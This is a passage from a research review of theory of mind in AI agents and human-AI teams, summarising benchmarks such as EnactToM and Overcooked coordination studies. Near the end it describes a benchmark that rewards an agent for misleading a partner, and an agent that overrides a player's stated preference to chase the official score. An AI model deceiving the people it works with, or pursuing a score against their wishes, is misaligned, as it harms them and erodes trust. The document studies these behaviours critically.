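All these questions test literal theory of mind. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 300 tasks, also tests the functional kind. In each task, two or more agents work in a simulated house. Each agent has private information, can enter only some rooms and can send only a few messages. For example, one agent may know which cabinet an object belongs in, but only its partner can reach the cabinet. At the end, the agents also answer questions about what the others know.

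Juneja and colleagues kept only the tasks that agents could finish with everyone's private information revealed, so later failures are unlikely to come from trouble navigating the house or picking things up. They then tested seven language models three times on each task. The table shows the average percentage of successful attempts for four of them.

| | Standard: finished the task | Standard: answered correctly | Hard: finished the task | Hard: answered correctly |
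|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2 | 27.5 | 6.7 | 63.3 |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5 | 27.5 | 4.2 | 42.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 3.3 | 44.2 |
| o3 | 12.5 | 34.2 | 5.0 | 52.5 |

Although the seven models answered 45% of the questions on the hard tasks correctly, Juneja and colleagues emphasise that no model finished any of those tasks on all three attempts. That no model did so is less surprising than it sounds, because a model that succeeds 6.7% of the time would rarely succeed three times in a row. The hard tasks were also meant to make current models fail, since the program that wrote them learned mainly from earlier failures.

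The gap between answering and acting isn't consistent either. Both Gemini models completed the standard tasks more often than they answered the questions about them correctly. All seven models scored higher on the questions for the hard tasks, which makes the gap there look wider. The paper describes 150 tasks in each set, but its percentages and margins of error fit 40, so the results may also rest on fewer tasks than stated.

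Juneja and colleagues examined 40 failures and traced 37 to poor coordination over who knew what. In one, an agent revealed the right cabinet only after its partners had used up their messages and put the object in the wrong one. In another, an agent kept asking its partner to do something in a room the partner couldn't enter. Models struggled even when a task didn't require reasoning about nested knowledge, so the depth of reasoning wasn't the main problem.

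*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) points to another weakness. In its tests, models must act to give someone else a belief, rather than answer questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success were about one-sixth as high when the belief had to be false as when it had to be true. People also found false beliefs harder to create.

The seven models in EnactToM had to track their partners' knowledge on their own. BayesBeliefAgent acted on its beliefs more often when a separate tracker could interrupt it. A similar tracker might have prompted the EnactToM agents to mention the cabinet in time, but EnactToM didn't test this.

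## Do these models improve teams that include people?

The agents in EnactToM worked only with each other. Researchers have studied teams that include people by fitting models to records of human teams, simulating what an agent could have done for those teams, and having people work directly with an agent. They can use records to test whether an agent would have understood a real team, but they can learn how people respond to its help only by having people work with it.

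### Inferring what teammates know from their messages

People often fail to tell their teammates what they need to know, much as the EnactToM agents did. Psychologists study this with the Hidden Profile task, in which everyone in a group knows certain facts and each person also knows some that nobody else does. Groups tend to discuss the facts everyone knows and not mention the rest, partly because people assume others already know what they know.

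Westby and Riedl (2022), in *Collective Intelligence in Human-AI Teams*, analysed records of 145 people in teams of five, who had five minutes to solve an art theft by text chat. There were five suspects, and six clues that together made the culprit obvious. Each person had one clue that the whole team shared and one private clue, and could chat only with certain teammates. People named the right culprit 66.2% of the time.

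Westby and Riedl gave each person a "shadow", an artificial agent that received her two clues and every message she sent or received. The shadow keeps one set of probabilities for what she believes about the suspects, which starts from her clues and changes with the messages she sends. For each teammate she can talk to, it keeps another set, which starts with all suspects equally likely and changes with that teammate's messages. Westby and Riedl coded each message by hand as a strong or weak "yes" or "no" about a suspect, so the shadow doesn't have to understand language.

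After each message, the shadow updates the sender's probabilities:

new P(suspect) ∝ P(suspect) × L^(−log P(suspect))

L is the weight of the message for that suspect, above 1 for a "yes" and below 1 for a "no". Bayes' rule would use L itself, but here the exponent gets smaller as the probability approaches 1, so messages have less effect on a suspect whom the sender already seems sure about.

Suppose a teammate writes that it might be suspect 4, and this message has a weight of 1.4. If the shadow gave every suspect a probability of 0.20, suspect 4 rises to 0.30, compared with 0.26 under Bayes' rule. If suspect 4 was already at 0.80, the same message raises the probability only to 0.81, compared with 0.85 under Bayes' rule. This smaller increase keeps a teammate who repeats herself from looking more and more certain, but the shadow also responds slowly when she changes her mind. A flat denial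 with a weight of 0.35 would lower the probability from 0.80 to 0.76, whereas Bayes' rule would lower it to 0.58.

To reach its own answer, the shadow combines all these beliefs:

P(suspect) ∝ P_own(suspect) × Π P_teammate(suspect)^α_D

The shadow does not use the teammates' beliefs if α_D is 0, and it counts each teammate's beliefs as much as the person's own if α_D is 1.

Westby and Riedl also use α_D to measure social perceptiveness, or how much attention a person pays to what others know. They find the value of α_D that best explains each person's answer. A team's average α_D explained 51% of the variation in team scores. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same answers determine both α_D and the score.

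Their other measure, α_C, uses only the messages. Whenever a person sends one, her shadow calculates how surprising it should be to the recipient, given what the recipient seems to believe. People who tell teammates things they don't already know score high. After a quarter of a team's messages, its average α_C explained about 8% of the variation in final scores. The standard test of social perceptiveness, in which people judge feelings from photographs of eyes, explained between 0% and 3% in a much larger set of groups. But the 8% is a rough estimate from 29 teams, and it is too little to predict how any particular team will do. The best teams sent surprising messages early and then confirmed what they had agreed, while weak teams were still surprising each other near the end.

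### What the simulated messages added

The table compares the people's answers with those of their shadows.

| Who answered | Correct |
|---|---|
| The people in the experiment | 66.2% |
| Their shadows, with the same clues and messages | 77.2% |
| The shadows, after exchanging random extra messages | 79.0% |
| The shadows, after exchanging chosen extra messages | 82.1% |

The last two rows come from a counterfactual simulation. In the last row, each shadow could pass on one message from the recorded chat to each connected teammate. It chose the message that would bring that teammate's apparent beliefs closest to its own, and sent nothing if no message would help. The people never received these messages, and the scores are for the shadows' answers.

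The improvement over the human teams is 15.9 percentage points, but 11 of those come from replacing people's answers with the shadows'. Sending random messages adds 1.8, and choosing the right message for each teammate adds the remaining 3.1. Westby and Riedl had also tuned the message weights on these same teams to get the highest score.

Real people might gain less from the extra messages, because they had trouble using the ones they already had. They did worse when they could talk to more teammates, even though they got more information. The shadows did best with four teammates. The weights that best explained people's answers suggest that they ignored hints that a suspect was probably innocent and gave too little weight to hints of guilt. Westby and Riedl say that people also paid too little attention to flat denials, but their fitted weights suggest the opposite. A smaller weight for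 a denial rules a suspect out more firmly, and the weight was 0.1 in the model that best explained people's answers and 0.35 in the model that scored highest.

### Finding a false belief in a rescue team

ASIST, the DARPA programme, also recorded human teams. *Probabilistic Modeling of Human Teams to Infer False Beliefs* (Soares, Pyarelal and Barnard, 2021) describes teams of three who had 15 minutes to search a collapsed office building in Minecraft. Players could leave numbered markers outside rooms to tell each other what was inside. For two of the players, marker 1 meant "no victim here" and marker 2 meant "regular victims here". The third player's instructions swapped these meanings, and nobody warned the team that instructions might differ.

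An agent called ToMCAT tried to work out which player had the reversed instructions. A player who puts down marker 2 just after having a victim in view probably has the usual instructions. If she puts down marker 1 instead, she may have the reversed ones, or she may be copying her teammates, so ToMCAT keeps a separate probability for the meaning the team as a whole has adopted. It assumes that players notice every victim on their screens and remember each one for about five seconds.

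Across 52 missions, ToMCAT identified the right player 65% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. On 12 other missions, it was right 41% of the time and human observers were right 33% of the time. The difference is about one mission, and five correct answers out of 12 is hardly better than chance.

ToMCAT only analysed recordings, so it could not show whether correcting the mistaken player would have helped the team rescue more victims. It also did not use what the players said, although they could talk throughout and may sometimes have cleared up the confusion themselves.

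Real players are harder to predict than dots in a maze. In another ASIST project, *Using Features at Multiple Temporal and Spatial Resolutions to Predict Human Behavior*, Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2022) trained a neural network to predict which victim or doorway a rescuer was heading for. They note that people often behave irrationally from one step to the next, but that their behaviour can look rational on a coarser scale, such as the order in which they visit rooms. The network therefore uses both the last six moves and a record of the rooms already searched.

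### Playing with an agent that has practised on a model of people

Live trials have mostly used *Overcooked*. The best known early one is by Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. They argue that an agent that expects perfect play does better than it expected when an opponent makes a mistake in a competitive game, but can do worse when a partner makes one in a cooperative game. In their example, an agent chooses a branch that is worth 8 if its partner then picks the best option, but the partner picks a different one and the agent gets 1.

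Agents that learn by playing with copies of themselves never meet a partner who plays like a person. Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of people playing and trained a network to imitate them, a technique called behaviour cloning. The network predicts a person's next action from the current situation, without representing that person's goals or beliefs. Carroll and colleagues then trained an agent by reinforcement learning with this network as its partner.

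Sixty people recruited online each played in five kitchens with one type of agent. Teams with the agent that had practised with the imitator scored significantly higher than teams with an agent trained with copies of itself (p = 0.01) or one trained in a population of agents that learned together (p < 0.01). They did better in three kitchens and about as well as the best alternative in the other two, and they sometimes outscored pairs of people.

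This is good evidence that an agent works better with people if it expects them to behave like people, but weak evidence about whether the agent needs theory of mind, because imitation was enough. The quality of the model also mattered. Carroll and colleagues found that the imitator predicted people badly in the two kitchens where its partner showed no advantage. In simulation, a planning agent with an inaccurate model of its partner got stuck in loops and sometimes did far worse than it would have with the correct model.

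They also considered another explanation for their result. The imitator behaved more erratically than a trained agent, so practising with it may have helped simply by exposing its partner to more situations. They thought this unlikely, but conceded that training in enough different situations might recover most of the lost performance.

### Practising with many different partners

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, tested something close to that idea. They trained 32 agents separately, each with copies of itself, and saved a version of each from the beginning, middle and end of its training. This gave them 96 partners, ranging from novices to experts, with different habits, such as which way they walked round a counter. They then trained one agent to work well with all of them. This method, Fictitious Co-Play, uses no recordings of people.

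In their trial, 114 people each played 20 one-minute rounds with various agents. Teams with the new agent delivered more soup than teams with any other type (every p < 0.001), including one trained on an imitator as in Carroll and colleagues' study. People also preferred the new agent to all the others. When Strouse and colleagues trained the agent without the early versions as unskilled partners, its deliveries with a simulated human fell from 10.6 to 4.7, and it also did significantly worse with real people.

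So an agent can become a good partner to people without a model of how people behave. But the imitator was at a disadvantage in this comparison, because it had learned from only half of the five games recorded for each kitchen. The result may reflect this lack of data as much as the value of modelling people.

*Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reached a different result in a harder kitchen. In the study, 80 people played with nine agents in two kitchens. In the new, harder one, players could make onion or tomato soup, and a wrong ingredient could ruin the dish. There, the agent trained on an imitator beat Fictitious Co-Play and two other methods that rely on varied simulated partners.

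Liang and colleagues also presented GAMMA, one of the reinforcement-learning agents that BayesBeliefAgent competed against. Like TALENTS, GAMMA uses a variational autoencoder to learn the range of styles in a set of recorded games. It then generates partners with new combinations of those styles and practises with them. In the new kitchen, this raised the score of the best method based on simulated partners from 64 to 88. A version that used both simulated games and a small number of human ones did best in both kitchens, beating the strongest earlier methods by 60% and 43%.

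Simulated partners and recordings therefore seem to complement each other, since simulated partners supply varied behavior and recordings show which of that behavior is human. But GAMMA uses its partner model only for training. The trained agent responds to what is happening in the kitchen without calculating how likely its partner is to have each style or goal.

Training an agent with varied partners isn't always enough. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trains an agent on partners whose habits clash. In a trial with 25 people in a simple ring-shaped kitchen, this was the only one of four agents to score higher with people than an expert human partner did (p = 0.045). Liang and colleagues tested the same method in the kitchen with two soups, where the agent never learned to use the tomatoes. Partners that make different soups can leave a pot in a state nobody can fix,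 and the method avoids grouping such partners together. The best training method evidently depends on the kitchen, and none of these comparisons included an agent that uses Bayesian theory of mind.

### Switching theory of mind on and off

Some trials, such as that of AssistanceZero, compare whole assistants that differ in several ways. A more direct test is to have people work with the same agent with and without its theory of mind.

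In *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) had 68 people play a real-time burger-making game with an agent run by the language model GPT-4o mini. Each person played both with and without a module in the agent that inferred the person's intentions from their actions and messages. People were split into four groups, in which the person, the agent, both or neither could send messages.

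The theory-of-mind module had no significant effect on the team's score. People understood the agent better when the module was on, and felt that the agent understood them better. They based this mostly on what the agent did, especially whether it fitted its actions to theirs, and often overlooked its messages. Teams in which both sides could send messages scored lower than the rest. Most participants thought that messages added to their work, and under the kitchen task's time pressure, reading a helpful message can take more time than it saves.

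With 68 people, the study could have missed a modest benefit. Its module used GPT-4o mini, now an old model, to write out inferences about the person, without explicit Bayesian inference. A better model or explicit Bayesian inference could still help.

*DPMT* (2025) reports that its theory-of-mind module did improve scores in a similar game. The human player followed a fixed strategy, which makes the comparison cleaner. But the player couldn't adapt to the agent or change her mind, so the experiment is closer to a test with a simulated partner.

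More recent evidence comes from conversation. In *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether four techniques that raise language models' scores on theory-of-mind questions also make the models more useful. Two techniques use special prompts, and two train the model further. The researchers applied them to GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B.

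In tests on tasks such as mathematics, coding and editing, which used simulated users instead of people, none of the techniques gave a statistically significant improvement. On one set of questions, changes in overall accuracy ranged from a gain of 0.25 percentage points to a loss of 1.76. Results were better for emotional support, where GPT-4o improved significantly on standard ratings of its replies, although further training made Llama worse on safety and ethics.

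Gong and colleagues then asked 100 people to discuss a problem that mattered to them, such as pressure at work or university, and to rank replies from different versions of a model. The improvements were often too subtle for people to notice. A higher score on questions about minds didn't reliably make a model a better partner, which adds evidence from live conversations for the distinction between literal and functional theory of mind. However, both models are old and neither used Bayesian inference.

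### People adapt to the AI as well

In all these trials, people were also forming beliefs about the agent. Carroll and colleagues describe an agent that always carried soup along the same path, even when its partner was in the way, so people learned to move aside. In another kitchen, agents that would walk only clockwise or only anticlockwise kept bumping into people until the people gave way.

When people adapt to an agent, they can hide its faults, because the score rises even though only one side has adapted. Carroll and colleagues think this explains why their agent's advantage was smaller with real people than in simulation. The stubborn agents gained most from people's flexibility. Liang and colleagues say people may make up for a bad partner by doing the job themselves, so they also asked participants how well each agent coordinated and how frustrating it was. In Strouse and colleagues'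 trial, two types of agent helped people deliver about the same amount of soup, but people clearly preferred one of them.

When people adapt to an agent, this also affects what the agent can infer from their behaviour. Suppose a robot thinks a cook is equally likely to want the pot or the plates, and she steps away from the pot. If she would do this with probability 0.1 when she wants the pot and 0.6 when she wants the plates, the robot should raise its probability that she wants the plates to 0.86. But if she has learned that the robot never gives way, she may step away with probability 0.6 whatever she wants. The robot should then keep its estimate at 0.50, because her action is equally likely under either goal. A robot that doesn't model what she has learned about it will wrongly treat her stepping away as evidence that she wants the plates.

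An agent can also make itself easier to understand. *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024) adds a display to *Overcooked* that shows the AI's predicted next few moves as arrows on the floor. The person can then plan around the agent without guessing what it will do or reading a message.

Riedl and Weidmann analysed the largest dataset on the people in human-AI teams. Working with AI raised accuracy by about 24 percentage points with GPT-4o and 16 with Llama-3.1-8B. The two models were 32 points apart on their own but only about six apart when working with a person, so people evidently made up for much of the weaker model's disadvantage. People also improved on questions that the AI couldn't solve alone.

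Skill at working with AI was only moderately correlated with skill at working alone (0.34), and theory of mind was linked only to skill at working with AI. Riedl and Weidmann found no measurable benefit from having the AI for people whose prompts showed no sign of theory of mind, though this estimate is very uncertain. Fuller prompts may explain the link, since people who think about what the AI doesn't know tend to write them, and they may get better answers whatever the writer was thinking. The link remained after Riedl and Weidmann controlled for the prompts' length, readability and spelling, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

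### Wrong help, unwanted help and surveillance

An agent that acts on a wrong inference may be worse than one that does nothing, particularly if people trust it. Riedl and Weidmann also looked at data on 1,621 people who answered questions either alone or with an AI's advice and explanation, which they couldn't discuss with the AI. On every question where the AI was wrong, people with advice did worse than people without it. The AI wasn't modelling anyone's mind, but an assistant that is confidently wrong about what someone wants could mislead them in the same way. *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence* points out that more reasoning doesn't prevent this, because an agent that misunderstands what kind of situation it is in can reason deeply and still solve the wrong problem.

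People can also lose control of their own task. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a player who doesn't like onions and wants to make tomato soup. An agent trained by Fictitious Co-Play adds onions to the pot anyway, which makes the soup worthless. The agent was pursuing the official score and had never trained with a partner who wanted anything else. In this case, it needs to infer more about the person. Strouse and colleagues, who developed Fictitious Co-Play, acknowledge that the method needs a known, fixed reward and can produce poor partners if people approach the task with different aims.

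An agent that infers people's goals or beliefs must observe them while they work. Strouse and colleagues give privacy as one reason to train without human data, but that only removes the need for recordings to train on. The agent's inferences can also be sensitive. Westby and Riedl suggest using α_C to monitor a team in real time and decide when to step in. A manager could use the same figure to rank employees by social skill from a quarter of their messages, but α_C explains 8% of the variation between teams, which is too little to justify such a ranking.

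The same inferences can also work against a person. An agent that knows what someone believes can correct a mistaken belief, leave it alone because it is useful, or encourage it. *Belief Without Behavior* (2026) tests AI models on both helping and hindering a partner. One agent knows which box holds a treasure, and a second agent tries to find the treasure by watching the first one's movements and expressions. The first agent is rewarded in one mode for helping its partner and in the other for keeping its partner away from the right box. It can make the same inferences about its partner's beliefs in both modes.

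### Inspecting and correcting an agent's beliefs

One defence of explicit models is that people can inspect them. Unlike a network trained on varied partners, a Bayesian agent has a list of hypotheses about what a teammate wants, with a probability for each. In principle, the teammate or an engineer can read that list and correct the agent when it is wrong.

ToMCAT offers some evidence for this. Soares and colleagues could follow its beliefs through a mission and see which marker had changed them. In one mission, it first inferred the wrong set of instructions from a player's marker, then corrected this inference as she placed more markers. They could also trace most of its failures to particular causes, such as players hardly using markers, or placing the wrong one and immediately replacing it. Several of these problems have simple fixes.

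In those cases, researchers examined recordings afterwards. None of the live trials above tested whether teammates could find and correct an agent's wrong belief while working, or whether they would have time. The messages in Zhang and colleagues' kitchen experiment suggest that even a short explanation can be a burden. People may also be able to correct an agent without inspecting its beliefs. The people who tested AssistanceZero corrected it by breaking a misplaced block, without ever seeing its probabilities.

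A visible list can also mislead if the right answer isn't on it. One of the rescuers used marker 2 to keep track of rooms with rubble to clear. ToMCAT had only two possible meanings for that marker, and since there were no victims nearby, it inferred that the player was the one with the reversed instructions. Anyone checking its beliefs would have seen a clear answer supported by evidence, and would have had to know about the rubble to spot the mistake.
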